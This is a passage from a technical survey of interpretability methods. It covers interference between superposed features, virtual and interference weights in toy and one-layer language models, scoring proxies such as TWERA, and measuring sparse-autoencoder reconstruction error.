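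A value equal to the random baseline isn't reassuring either, since a frozen random decoder would match it perfectly.

### Typical interference when features are independent

The interference in a readout of feature i is Iᵢ = Σ cᵢⱼ fⱼ, summed over every j other than i. For fixed directions, its variance over a sample of text is

Var(Iᵢ) = Σⱼ Σₖ cᵢⱼ cᵢₖ Cov(fⱼ, fₖ)

If the features are independent, the covariances between them are zero and the variance reduces to Σⱼ cᵢⱼ² Var(fⱼ). So the squared overlaps are the right terms to sum in this case, each weighted by its feature's variance.

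If feature directions are random in m dimensions, each squared overlap averages 1/m, and overlaps with different features are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign. On a token where the other features have values f₁, f₂, …, the interference typically has size √(Σ fⱼ² / m). If k of those features are active at value 1 and the rest are 0, this is √(k/m).

With m = 2304, √m is 48. The typical interference is √20/48, or about 0.09, with twenty active features, and 10/48, or about 0.21, with a hundred. An active feature has value 1 in this example, so the interference is about 9 or 21 per cent of the signal.

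If feature directions are random and the number of features active on a token is fixed, typical interference does not depend on d, the total number of features. It is the same for a model with a billion features as for one with 70,000. Average interference therefore depends far more on L0 and the width of the stream than on the size of the dictionary.

The formula is also sensitive to unequal feature values. If one of the hundred features has value 10 and the rest have value 1, the typical interference rises from 0.21 to 0.29, because the strong feature adds as much to the sum of squares as a hundred features with value 1. Interference affects weak features most. The signal of a feature with value 0.2 is no larger than the typical interference from a hundred features with value 1.

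A slight shift in the average overlap can matter more than all of this. If every cosine in the dictionary were higher than in the random case by 0.01, half the typical overlap, the total squared overlap would rise by only about 23 per cent. But the shift has the same sign for every pair, so a hundred active features would add 1.0 to every readout, as much as the signal itself. A bias term in the readout can subtract the part that is the same on every token, but not the part that varies with the number of active features, so readouts on a token with 120 active features would still be 0.2 higher than on a token with 100. The rightward shift in the multi-layer dictionaries therefore deserves attention even though it is small.

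Reconstruction error can overstate how much interference a better readout would remove. Shi and colleagues compare the simple readout, which uses each feature's own direction, with the best possible linear one. For independent features of equal variance on evenly spread directions, the best readout has a squared error d/m times smaller, or 32 times smaller for the Gemma shape. But in this case the best readout is just the simple one multiplied by m/d, so it shrinks the signal and the interference equally and leaves their ratio unchanged.

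### What a threshold can remove

Real networks apply nonlinear functions to their readouts, which can remove some interference. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two situations. In alternating interference, feature B is active and feature A is not, and the network has to avoid a false reading of A. In simultaneous interference, both are active, and the network has to read A at its normal strength despite B's contribution.

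Suppose features A and B have value 1 when active and their directions overlap by 0.3. The network subtracts 0.3 from the readout of A and applies a ReLU.

| Active features | Readout of A | After subtracting 0.3 and applying the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0.3 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0.7 |
| Both | 1.3 | 1 |

The threshold removes the alternating interference completely, since B alone now produces zero. The simultaneous interference remains, because the output for A is still 0.3 higher when B is also active. The network can scale the output up so that A alone gives 1 again, but then A and B together give 1.43. To remove the gap, the activation function would have to rise somewhere below 1 and be flat between 1 and 1.3. The usual choices, ReLU and the similar but smooth GELU, keep rising over that range.

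The sign of the overlap also matters. As in the triangle, a ReLU removes negative interference when only one feature is active, without needing a bias, which would shrink the signal. Elhage and colleagues say this is why their toy networks tended to learn arrangements with negative overlaps.

Low feature frequency also favours superposition. Suppose features A and B are independent and each is active with probability p. B is active without A, causing alternating interference on A, with probability p(1 − p), which is nearly proportional to p when p is small. Both are active, causing simultaneous interference, with probability p². At p = 0.01, alternating interference on A occurs on about one input in a hundred, and simultaneous interference on one in ten thousand. The benefit of representing a feature is also proportional to p. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that simultaneous interference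 mostly determines whether a network uses superposition, and that this interference stops mattering for features that are rare and uncorrelated enough.

The argument applies to one pair of features at a time, but language model activations contain many active features at once. When A is active, any particular B is probably inactive, but dozens of other features are active, so there is almost always some simultaneous interference with A. Alternating interference also adds up across features, and the threshold has to exceed the total.

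The random-direction model can be used to estimate how often interference makes an inactive feature appear active. Suppose there are 73,728 features in 2,304 dimensions, each with value 1 when active, and a feature counts as present when its readout exceeds 0.5. With 20 active features, an inactive feature appears to be present only once every few hundred tokens. With 100 active features, the typical interference is 0.21 and each inactive feature has only a 0.8 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, but there are so many inactive features that about 600 exceed it on each token. Raising the threshold to 0.8 cuts this to about five, but the readout then misses around 17 of the 100 active features. Interference of this size therefore makes a simple readout of the whole dictionary unreliable. An SAE encoder can do better because it can learn reading directions that depend on which features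 occur together.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that binary features tolerate more interference than continuous ones, because a small value of a continuous feature looks the same as leakage from another feature. Word sequences are an especially easy case because two of them, such as "social security" and "prime factors", can't end at the same token, so they never interfere at the same time. Whether a text is in French is also binary, but a network may have to infer this from many small clues and so represent it more like a continuous quantity.

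The results above concern features that the network has already computed and stored in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish this storage from computation in superposition, in which a layer of neurons computes more features than it has neurons. The neurons' nonlinearities then create additional interference, which dot products between directions do not measure.

### When features occur together

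Features in text are not independent. A passage about baseball may activate ten baseball features, and a model may well place their directions near each other. Suppose that each feature has value 1 and overlaps the direction for "umpire" by 0.1. Together they add 1.0 to the readout of "umpire", so the passage appears to mention an umpire even if it doesn't. Ten features with random directions would typically add 0.07.

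Overlaps of ordinary size can also add up when their signs agree. The covariance terms in the variance formula account for this on average, because features that tend to occur together raise the variance if they overlap feature i with the same sign and lower it if they overlap it with opposite signs. Bounding the sum in the worst case is a separate problem that requires a proof.

The interfering features may also be correlated with feature i. If feature i represents umpires, for example, the baseball features are more likely to be active when the passage mentions an umpire, so their contribution is partly evidence for feature i. In that case, the interference can't be modelled as noise independent of the signal.

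### Interference that helps

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studies this possibility with real word statistics and known features, in a setting it calls bag-of-words superposition. Each input is a binary vector recording which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. An autoencoder of the kind used by Elhage and colleagues compresses this vector into fewer dimensions and reconstructs it. Each word is a feature, its direction is a column of the weight matrix, and features co-occur as the words do in the text.

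A two-word example shows how interference can help. Suppose that two words always appear together, and the network represents both in a single dimension, with the same direction and length 1/√2. When they appear, each word contributes ½ to its own reconstruction and receives the other ½ as interference from the other word, so both reconstructions are exactly 1. If one word appears alone, both reconstructions are ½.

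Without the ReLU, the best autoencoder projects the data onto the first m principal components, the directions of greatest variance. If the data lie entirely within these components, the interference on feature i equals (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ. This is proportional to the feature's own value and makes up for what is lost because wᵢ is shorter than unit length. Real text fits into m components only approximately, so some harmful interference remains, and a ReLU with a negative bias can filter out part of it.

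A network's strategy depends on how many dimensions it has. In a test with 12 artificial features correlated in a circle, the ReLU network reproduced the circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions, used antipodal pairs with 6 to 10, and gave every feature its own dimension with 12. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours the helpful arrangement because shared directions can be shorter. Their squared lengths add up to about m, compared with about d when every feature has a direction of length one.

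The directions for the months of the year formed a circle in the network trained on text, as they do in some language models. No two month directions were perpendicular, yet a linear decoder without a ReLU could reconstruct the months with an R² of 0.98. The direction for "December" also contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas". If a passage mentioned all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled, which prevented a false positive.

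The words associated with the Beatles are a stronger case. When the input contained only "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word with an R² near zero. On ordinary text, the R² was above 0.5, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the test passages containing "Beatles". When similar passages didn't mention the Beatles, the negative bias and the ReLU usually kept the output for the word at zero. Someone who tested the feature only in isolation would conclude that the network had failed to store it.

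In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, with R² = 0.5 as the cut-off, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder. A network can even use both linear and nonlinear encoding for the same word.

These findings appear to conflict with the toy model results, in which networks avoid large overlaps between correlated features. The difference is probably due to the data. The paper notes that in the earlier experiments with correlated pairs, all the principal components carried substantial variance, so dropping some had little benefit. In text, a few components account for much of the variation. It is less certain that the finding carries over to language models, because the experiments use small autoencoders that read and write along the same directions and only have to reproduce their input. Language models do have clusters of related features,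 which is consistent with the finding but doesn't establish that the overlaps help.

It is therefore unsafe to assume that interference is noise. Squared overlaps are the wrong measure wherever features are strongly correlated, because squaring discards the sign, which distinguishes helpful interference from harmful. Help that depends on features co-occurring disappears when they don't co-occur. For example, a passage that mentions Christmas in July loses the contribution from "December". A proof about all inputs in a set can't rely on helpful interference unless it is guaranteed for every input in the set.

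### Measuring the total on a sample of text

Computing the interference directly is easy and avoids assuming independence. For a dictionary with unit-length decoder directions, the researcher runs the SAE on a token and adds up the active latents' contributions, leaving out the decoder bias. The researcher then takes the dot product of this sum with wᵢ and subtracts latent i's own value. The result is Iᵢ as the dictionary represents it. To find how latent i responds to the others, the researcher uses latent i's encoder vector in place of wᵢ.

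It helps to separate tokens where latent i is active from tokens where it is inactive, because a threshold can filter out interference only on the inactive ones. The researcher can also fit a straight line that predicts Iᵢ from the latent's value on a broad sample of tokens. A positive slope means interference tends to reinforce the feature. The scatter around the line is closer to noise.

Researchers can compare the measured spread of interference with two baselines. The first is the spread expected from random directions, √(Σ fⱼ² / m), computed from the latents active on each token. The second is the spread after shuffling each latent's values across tokens independently, which preserves how often and how strongly each latent fires but destroys co-occurrence. If the measured spread is larger than the shuffled one, features that occur together are reinforcing each other's interference. If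 the shuffled spread is larger than the formula predicts, the excess comes from directions that overlap more than random ones would.

### Counting effective features

Another approach estimates how many features a layer stores without comparing their directions. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) run an SAE over a sample and compute pᵢ, latent i's share of the total activation. They then calculate the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ and the number of effective features F = e^H. If a hundred latents have equal shares, F is 100. Unequal shares give a smaller number, so rare and weak latents count for less. The measure of superposition is F/N, where N is the number of neurons, and a ratio above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons.

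Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy networks that compress 20 features into 5 neurons. The values obtained through SAEs had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed from the networks' own weights. On networks that solve parity problems, F levelled off as the dictionary grew if the SAE's sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept growing because the dictionary split features into ever finer pieces. Small transformers that sort or reverse sequences gave a ratio of at most 1, and their performance collapsed under further compression, as expected if their features are active too often to share dimensions.

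The only language model in the study is Pythia-70M, a small model. In its MLP layer 1, about 21,000 latents were active on the sample. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for that layer, while a caption gives 10,000, or about 20 times the number of neurons. Either figure implies heavy superposition, but they differ by nearly a factor of two, so the estimate is of limited use.

Bereska and colleagues also used F to test whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. If it does, training a network to resist such examples should reduce F. In image classifiers, this training reduced F for hard tasks and narrow networks but increased it for easy tasks and wide networks.

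The paper describes F as the minimum number of neurons that could hold the features without interference. This is doubtful for readouts. If four latents have activation shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent, F is about 1.2, but four features that can vary independently still need four perpendicular directions to avoid leaking into one another. The entropy gives little weight to the three rare features, but the worst-case interference may depend entirely on them. The formula also doesn't include overlap, so two layers with the same activation shares get the same F whether their directions are nearly perpendicular or tightly clustered.

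Errors in the dictionary also affect F. Feature splitting inflates it, and missing features lower it. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F to compare networks measured with identical SAE settings, and caution against reading it as a literal count.

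## Finding interference in the weights between features

Overlapping directions mix features within a single activation. A circuit also depends on the connections between features in different layers, where superposition creates spurious connections called interference weights, such as the one from "IN" to "utions".

### Why the connections overlap too

Imagine a network with a separate dimension for every feature. It could set the weight from each source feature j to each target feature i independently. Call this ideal weight W*ᵢⱼ. A real network has to fit the same connections through fewer dimensions, and a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) calls the result weight superposition. If xⱼ is the direction of source feature j and yᵢ is the direction of target feature i, the compressed weight matrix is roughly

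W = Σ W*ₖₗ yₖxₗᵀ, where the sum runs over every source l and target k.

To recover the connection from j to i, we multiply W by the two directions. If all directions have length one, this gives

yᵢᵀW xⱼ = W*ᵢⱼ + Σ W*ₖₗ (yᵢ · yₖ)(xₗ · xⱼ), where the sum runs over every other pair.

The second term is like the interference in a readout, except that each unwanted contribution depends on two overlaps, one at the source and one at the target. Suppose the only ideal weight is 1, from "dog" to "barking". If "Tuesday" overlaps "dog" by 0.2 and "tax" overlaps "barking" by 0.1, the compressed network also has a weight of 0.2 from "Tuesday" to "barking", 0.1 from "dog" to "tax" and 0.02 from "Tuesday" to "tax". In a real network, thousands of ideal weights add unwanted weights like these to the same pairs of features, and these sum together.

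Even a researcher who knew every feature direction exactly would find spurious connections in the weights if the model had too few parameters to set each connection independently. For example, a model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions has about 16.8 million direct connections from tokens to logits, but its embedding and output matrices contain only 2.1 million numbers.

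Olah and colleagues have come to doubt the formula's assumption that the contributions of different circuits add. In their example, a network has to double two features that it stores in opposite directions along a single dimension. One weight of 2 doubles both, but the formula gives a weight of 4 because it adds a 2 for each feature. The two circuits need the same weight, so they can share it, and Olah and colleagues suggest that in such cases the compressed weight is closer to the maximum of the circuits' contributions than to their sum. If so, standard methods for recovering a sparse signal from a compressed one may fail on weights, because those methods require the compression to be linear.

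### Computing a virtual weight

A virtual weight is the direct linear effect of one unit on another, and researchers find it by multiplying the matrices between the two. For latents in two transcoders at different layers, it is a single dot product. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the contribution of an earlier latent s to a later latent t on the same token as

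aₛ (dₛ · eₜ)

Here aₛ is the activation of s, dₛ is its decoder vector and eₜ is the encoder vector of t. The virtual weight is the dot product of dₛ and eₜ, which stays the same even though the activation changes with the text.

With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the connection between two latents depends on the input text. An experiment on one input might show that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent, but not whether a latent for English surnames does too. With a transcoder, a researcher can calculate both connections from the weights. The same calculation gives the connections between tokens and latents. For one latent in GPT-2, the tokens with the largest direct connections were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so Dunefsky and colleagues could guess that it responds to Polish and similar surnames without looking at any text that activates it.

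Connections between different tokens go through attention, so the researcher includes in the calculation the matrix that an attention head applies to the information it moves. The result scales with how strongly the head attends to the earlier token. In the cross-layer transcoder of *Circuit Tracing*, each latent writes to several layers, so the researcher first adds up its decoder vectors for all the layers between the source and the target.

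Two details affect comparisons between virtual weights. Most models rescale the residual stream before reading from it, so the actual effect of a connection equals its virtual weight times a factor that varies from token to token. The scale of each latent is also arbitrary. Doubling a latent's encoder vector, bias and threshold while halving its decoder vector leaves the transcoder's output unchanged, but it doubles every virtual weight into the latent and halves every one out of it, so researchers should fix a scale for the latents before ranking connections by size.

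### Toy networks with known ideal weights

Olah and colleagues looked for interference weights in networks small enough to test every connection. They reused Elhage and colleagues' toy network, which compresses and then reconstructs features, and treated it as a circuit that copies each feature to itself. The ideal weight matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW. The first network stored 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 2 per cent of inputs.

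They consider two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the observed weight and the ideal one, which is roughly the weight that training would produce if it could set every virtual weight separately. The second classifies each virtual weight as either real or interference, based on how deleting it alone changes the loss, the prediction error that training minimizes. If the loss falls or stays the same, the weight is interference. For example, suppose compression has shrunk an ideal weight of 1 to 0.8. The difference of −0.2 is interference under the first definition, but the whole weight is real under the second because deleting it would raise the loss.

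Neither definition is practical to apply to every weight in a large model. The first requires training a matrix with an entry for each pair of features, and the second requires an ablation for each pair. The largest dictionary in *Circuit Tracing* has 30 million latents, which form hundreds of trillions of pairs.

Another test compares two networks that differ only in their random seed. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. After longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, but the interference weights still didn't. The comparison works because both networks have the same list of features. It would also work for connections from tokens to logits in two language models with the same vocabulary. Comparing latents would first require matching two dictionaries, and many latents have no good match.

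The first network's real and interference weights differed in size, which made them easier to tell apart than in language models, where the sizes overlap. Olah and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate a more complicated circuit, ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a sparse random matrix made of eight blocks. The network stored 128 features in 16 dimensions, and its real and interference weights overlapped in size. This overlap took some tuning to produce and did not last when training continued to convergence.

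The researchers then compared four easily computed proxies with the change in loss when a weight is deleted. The proxies were the size of the weight, its average contribution to the target, the same average with strong target activations counted more heavily, and how often the connection has any effect. A weight counted as real if deleting it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. Olah and colleagues found the proxies much more promising when scored by the share of the total loss reduction they captured than by the number of real weights they found. This suggests that most of the real weights the proxies missed had little effect on the loss.

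Another experiment, which used two sets of 100 features, helps explain why the size of a weight can mislead. Features from different sets never appeared together. Weights between the sets varied more than weights within a set, and some were very large and negative. A connection between two features that never appear together does no harm during training, so training does little to keep it small. Olah and colleagues call all these results very preliminary.

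### A one-layer language model written out in full

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies the second definition to a one-layer transformer trained on about 98 million tokens of English and code. The model has a residual stream of 256 dimensions, four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons, with about 2.9 million parameters in total. It has no normalization, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices. After training the model, the researchers trained a transcoder with 4,096 latents to replace the MLP.

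The researchers multiplied out the weights for every direct connection among the 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions, 4,096 latents and 4,096 logits. These connections fall into six families, and the number in each follows from the number of units and attention heads.

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position to logit | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to latent | 21.0 million |
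| Latent to logit | 16.8 million |
| Token or position to logit, through an attention head | 83.9 million |
| Token or position to latent, through an attention head | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions that set a head's attention | 104.9 million |

The weights between features total about 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. Together with a correction for the transcoder's error, they reproduce the original model's output exactly.

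Spurious connections can coexist with a correct prediction. For example, given "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts "E". Three paths contribute to this prediction, and each adds most to the score of a different wrong token: the direct path from the current token and position to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only token that gets a fairly high score from all three.

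### Scoring a weight by its effect

The researchers give each virtual weight two scores. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions. Let a be the list of changes the weight makes to the logits on one token, and let p be the model's probabilities for the next token. Effectiveness is

½ E[Varₚ(a)]

where Varₚ is the variance of the changes, weighted by the probabilities, and E is the average over text. The formula approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the predictions with and without the weight. The unit is the nat, which is also the unit of the model's loss.

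For a weight w that affects a single logit j, the formula becomes

½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the activation of the source. This shows how a large weight can have little effect. Suppose s = 1. A weight of 2 into a token with probability 0.001 scores 0.002, while a weight of 0.5 into a token with probability 0.3 scores 0.026, about 13 times as much.

Helpfulness is the average change in loss when the researchers delete the weight. A positive value means the weight helps the model predict text. Deleting a weight into logit j lowers that logit by sw, and the loss on that token changes by

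ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))), plus sw if token j actually comes next.

For a positive weight, the first term is negative because deleting the weight lowers token j's score, which improves the prediction when another token comes next. If sw = 0.5 and pⱼ = 0.3, deleting the weight lowers the loss by 0.13 when another token comes next and raises it by 0.37 when j does. The weight therefore helps on average if j comes next more than about 25 per cent of the time. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is positive although "utions" never comes next, so it makes the prediction worse every time.

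If a weight into a latent keeps that latent switched off, a formula that counts only active latents gives the weight a score of zero. The researchers instead recompute the latent's activation without the weight, to include cases where the latent would have switched on. They can estimate effectiveness for all 331 million weights in one pass over 537 million tokens. Computing helpfulness takes little compute for weights into logits but much more for the rest. Helpfulness is also noisy, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so the researchers estimated it for samples of weights over a billion tokens.

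### Which weights matter

The size of a virtual weight does not reliably indicate its importance. One latent responds to word endings in European languages, especially French, yet its largest weights go to tokens in Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful. But another latent responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights, which go to the Chinese full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters, are very helpful.

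Effectiveness is a better guide than weight size. When the researchers sort the connections from "IN" to the logits by effectiveness, "E" rises to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. The median weight among these connections is about a third the size of the largest, but the median effectiveness is 1/10,000 of the maximum, so most of the connections have sizeable weights but almost no effect. No gap separates effective weights from ineffective ones, so there is no natural cutoff between them.

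The researchers sampled 1,111 weights from all six families, oversampling the most and least effective. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This is what one would expect, because training puts strong pressure on harmful weights with large effects and little on those with small effects.

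To see how many weights the model needs, the researchers removed the least effective ones first and measured the loss on new text. Removing 45 per cent of the weights raised the loss by 0.00015 nats, removing 70 per cent by about 0.01, and removing 85 per cent by 0.07. The full model's loss is 3.38 nats and random guessing would give 8.32, so removing 85 per cent of the weights undoes about 1.4 per cent of the reduction in loss from training. Removing weights in order of size instead raised the loss far more, except among negative weights from latents to logits.

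The remaining 15 per cent is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the researchers kept only 1 per cent of the weights, which is close to the original model's parameter count, performance dropped sharply.

A better score might let them remove more weights, so they estimated how many weights are helpful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent had positive mean helpfulness and about 13 per cent had no effect. Many of the positive values were too small to distinguish from zero, but tens of per cent of the weights were significantly helpful. Harmful weights were nearly as common as helpful ones but much weaker, and the positive values added up to about 13 times as much as the negative ones.

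An estimated 2.43 per cent of all weights account for 90 per cent of the helpful total, and 13.6 per cent account for 99 per cent. The 2.43 per cent is about 8 million weights, less than three times the original number of parameters. But this estimate assumes that the effect of deleting many weights equals the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. The researchers have not built a model with only these 8 million weights, because they would first have to compute the helpfulness of every weight.

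They conclude that filtering alone won't produce a small readable model and that the problem lies partly in the choice of units. For example, the model may sort tokens by language or part of speech and then apply one simple rule to each group. That rule would become thousands of separate helpful weights if it were written out token by token.

Individual weights can also be misleading because their effects can cancel. One latent activates on newlines in code, but its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. Positions also reach the latent through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a small, roughly constant input. The newline token's weight is weakly positive. Other whitespace tokens have strong negative weights, which stop the latent from activating on them when attention gives it a similar input. A disturbance bound that added up the largest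 possible size of each position weight would greatly overestimate their combined effect.

### What the scores leave out

The transcoder doesn't predict the MLP's output perfectly. The researchers add the error back to the logits on every token, but neither score covers it because it doesn't come from any virtual weight. The scores may therefore miss some of the MLP's interference. Connections from tokens to logits avoid this problem because they don't involve the transcoder, which is why the "utions" example is the most reliable evidence in the study.

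Both scores are averages over training text, so rare events have little effect on them. The cut-off for removing 85 per cent of the weights was an effectiveness of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which adds up to 0.43 nats over the 537 million tokens in the sample. A weight that changed the prediction by 0.4 nats on one token and had no effect on the others would therefore fall below the cut-off. Such a weight is negligible for a model of ordinary text, but a proof that covers the rare input has to include it.

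Another limitation is that the scores describe deletions that are impossible in the original network. Each of its parameters contributes to many virtual weights, so no change to the parameters removes just one. To delete one, the researchers have to run the expanded model.

The methods also don't scale well. The expansion has an entry for every pair of units, and the researchers say that neither score is practical for frontier models except for the connections to logits. They chose a tiny model partly to make the most accurate measurements feasible.

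### Proxies for larger models

For larger models, *Circuit Tracing* combines virtual weights with statistics on which latents are active together. If V is the virtual weight from latent s to latent t, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

V × E[aₛ, counted only when t is active]

This is the average contribution of s to t over all tokens, including the ones that contribute zero. Since small activations are often hard to interpret, the target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens on which t is strongly active:

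V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

Suppose a virtual weight of 2 connects two latents that are never active together, and a weight of 0.1 connects a pair in which the source has value 5 whenever the target is active. TWERA scores the first connection 0 and the second 0.5. Because TWERA divides by E[aₜ], it doesn't lower a connection's score for having a rarely active target, unlike ERA.

In an 18-layer model, one latent promotes the names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights connect it to unrelated latents. Ranking its connections by TWERA removed most of the unrelated ones and kept the sensible ones, such as one to a latent for ultimate frisbee.

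TWERA has two known flaws. It gives some connections with tiny virtual weights high scores only because their latents are often active together, so the ranking may reflect co-occurrence in the text more than the model's weights. It also misses inhibition. If one latent always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, and their connection scores zero, just like an unused one. This is a serious problem for a proof, because a circuit may depend on a latent being kept inactive.

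Despite these flaws, the proxies may not be much worse than effectiveness. The 2026 study found that a modified form of expected attribution was quite similar to effectiveness on the one-layer model, although one of the modifications corrected for inhibition. The researchers think finding better units would help more than refining the score.

Another way to avoid interference is to study a narrow set of inputs. *Circuit Tracing* does this with 10,000 two-digit addition problems, keeping only the latents active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections make sense. For example, latents that detect a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 promote sums ending in 5. Restricting the inputs removes many spurious connections because their sources or targets are never active. A proof could benefit in the same way if it can establish which latents stay inactive on all its inputs.

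*Circuit Tracing* also gives an idea of how common unused connections are. The researchers checked which connections among 1,000 latents involved in addition ever had both ends active across about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion were never used. The 2026 study attributes this observation to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, but the *Circuit Tracing* appendix reports it for the 18-layer model. The evidence is only suggestive. A pair of latents that is active together on one token in a billion would probably not show up in 150 million tokens, and a large negative weight may seem unused because it stops one latent from activating when the other does.

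Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) tests whether TWERA can predict what a latent does. The researchers collected ten groups of three to five latents that looked alike in the passages that activate them and the tokens they directly promote. In each group, only one latent changed the model's answer to a given prompt when inhibited. A language model, Opus 4.7, then ranked the latents in each group from most to least likely to be that one. In the table, a score of 0 means Opus 4.7 always ranked the right latent first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

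| Information about each latent | Average rank of the right latent |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it | 0.457 |
| Passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Passages and downstream latents ranked by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In one case, two latents responded to the word "green". The first latent's downstream connections mostly concerned colour codes such as "#6dbe5b", while the second's included a latent that promotes the word "green". Only the second affected the answer to "What is the color of grass?", but inhibiting the first changed the answer to a question about the colour code for green.

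Downstream connections therefore contain some information about behaviour that the usual descriptions lack. The improvement is modest, though, and comes from only ten groups. The comparison also didn't include connections ranked by raw virtual weight, so it doesn't show that co-activation statistics caused the gain.

### Whether interference weights can be ignored

Olah and colleagues tentatively suggest that research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, may be able to ignore interference weights. They consider these weights essentially noise because they don't help the model, and training would largely remove them if it could adjust each virtual weight separately. Explanations of what the model has learned to do could then focus on the real weights. They think interference weights can quite likely be ignored, or at least matter much less than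 real ones, but they also write that the claim "warrants serious scrutiny" and that they are not fully convinced. They suspect that whether a whole model can be explained through its weights may depend on the answer.

Results from the one-layer model provide some support. The weights with the largest effects were helpful, and the harmful ones had smaller effects. But these are average effects on training text in one tiny model, and many harmful weights could still add up on a rare input. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, so anyone trying to protect a model against attack can't ignore these weights.

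Training loss is also an unreliable way to decide which weights are noise, because some weights may serve a purpose that the measured text never triggers. Suppose a model has a circuit for some dangerous behaviour that never occurs on that text. Deleting the circuit's weights would not change the loss on the text, so the second definition would classify them as interference. A filter based on loss could therefore remove the weights that an alignment researcher is looking for.

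A disturbance bound has to cover both real and spurious connections. It can leave out a connection only if the source feature is inactive on every input in the set.

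## How much of an activation the dictionary leaves unexplained

Virtual weights and overlaps between latents describe only the part of an activation that a dictionary represents. The remainder, the activation minus its reconstruction, also adds to the disturbance on a circuit, so a proof depends on how large the remainder is and whether a bigger dictionary would remove it.

### Computing the fraction

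The researcher runs the model on text that the SAE did not see in training, records the activations h at one layer, and passes each one through the SAE to get a reconstruction ĥ. The fraction of variance unexplained is

FVU = E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E is the average over tokens. An SAE that always outputs h̄ has an FVU of 1, and a perfect one has an FVU of 0. Since FVU compares squared lengths, its square root gives the relative size of the error. An FVU of 0.2 may sound small, but √0.2 is about 0.45, so the typical error is 45 per cent as long as the typical centred activation, meaning the activation minus its average.

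The researcher repeats the calculation for several widths at similar L0, and for several values of L0 at the same width, to see how the remainder depends on the dictionary. The researcher then fits a curve to FVU against width to estimate how much of the activation a much larger dictionary would leave unexplained.

Other definitions give different numbers. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) divides each token's squared error by the squared length of that token's activation, then averages the results. This counts every token equally, whereas FVU gives more weight to tokens with large activations. The paper also doesn't subtract the average activation, so a large average makes the relative error smaller.

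### Sparsity, token position and shrinkage

Allowing more active latents (a higher L0) lowers the error. Zaher and colleagues found this at every depth of Gemma 2 9B, and the same layers remained the hardest to reconstruct regardless of L0. Comparing dictionaries is therefore fair only at similar L0. A low FVU also means little if L0 is close to the number of dimensions, because almost any set of directions could then rebuild the activation.

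SAEs reconstruct the early tokens of a passage more easily than later ones, so *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) leaves out the first 200 tokens of each passage. Including them would lower the FVU without improving the dictionary.

Shrinkage occurs when an SAE finds the right latents but underestimates their values, often because its training penalizes large values. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) measures it by the factor γ for which ĥ/γ is closest to h on average. A γ below 1 indicates shrinkage. The effect on FVU is usually small. If the reconstruction explains 80 per cent of the variance at its best scale, shrinking it by 10 per cent raises the FVU by 0.1² × 0.8, or 0.008.

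The length of the reconstruction is not a reliable test for shrinkage. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10 per cent shorter than the activations, but O'Neill and colleagues found a γ close to 1 for Gemma Scope. These results are compatible because a reconstruction that omits a perpendicular remainder is shorter than the activation even if every latent has the right value. At an FVU of 0.2, its length is √0.8, or 89 per cent, of the activation's.

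### When one direction dominates

In many language models, a few tokens have enormous values in a few dimensions. These massive activations lie nearly along a single direction, which can account for most of the variance at a layer. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, separate this direction, the first principal component, from the rest. If it has a share s of the variance,

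FVU = s × (FVU along that direction) + (1 − s) × (FVU outside it)

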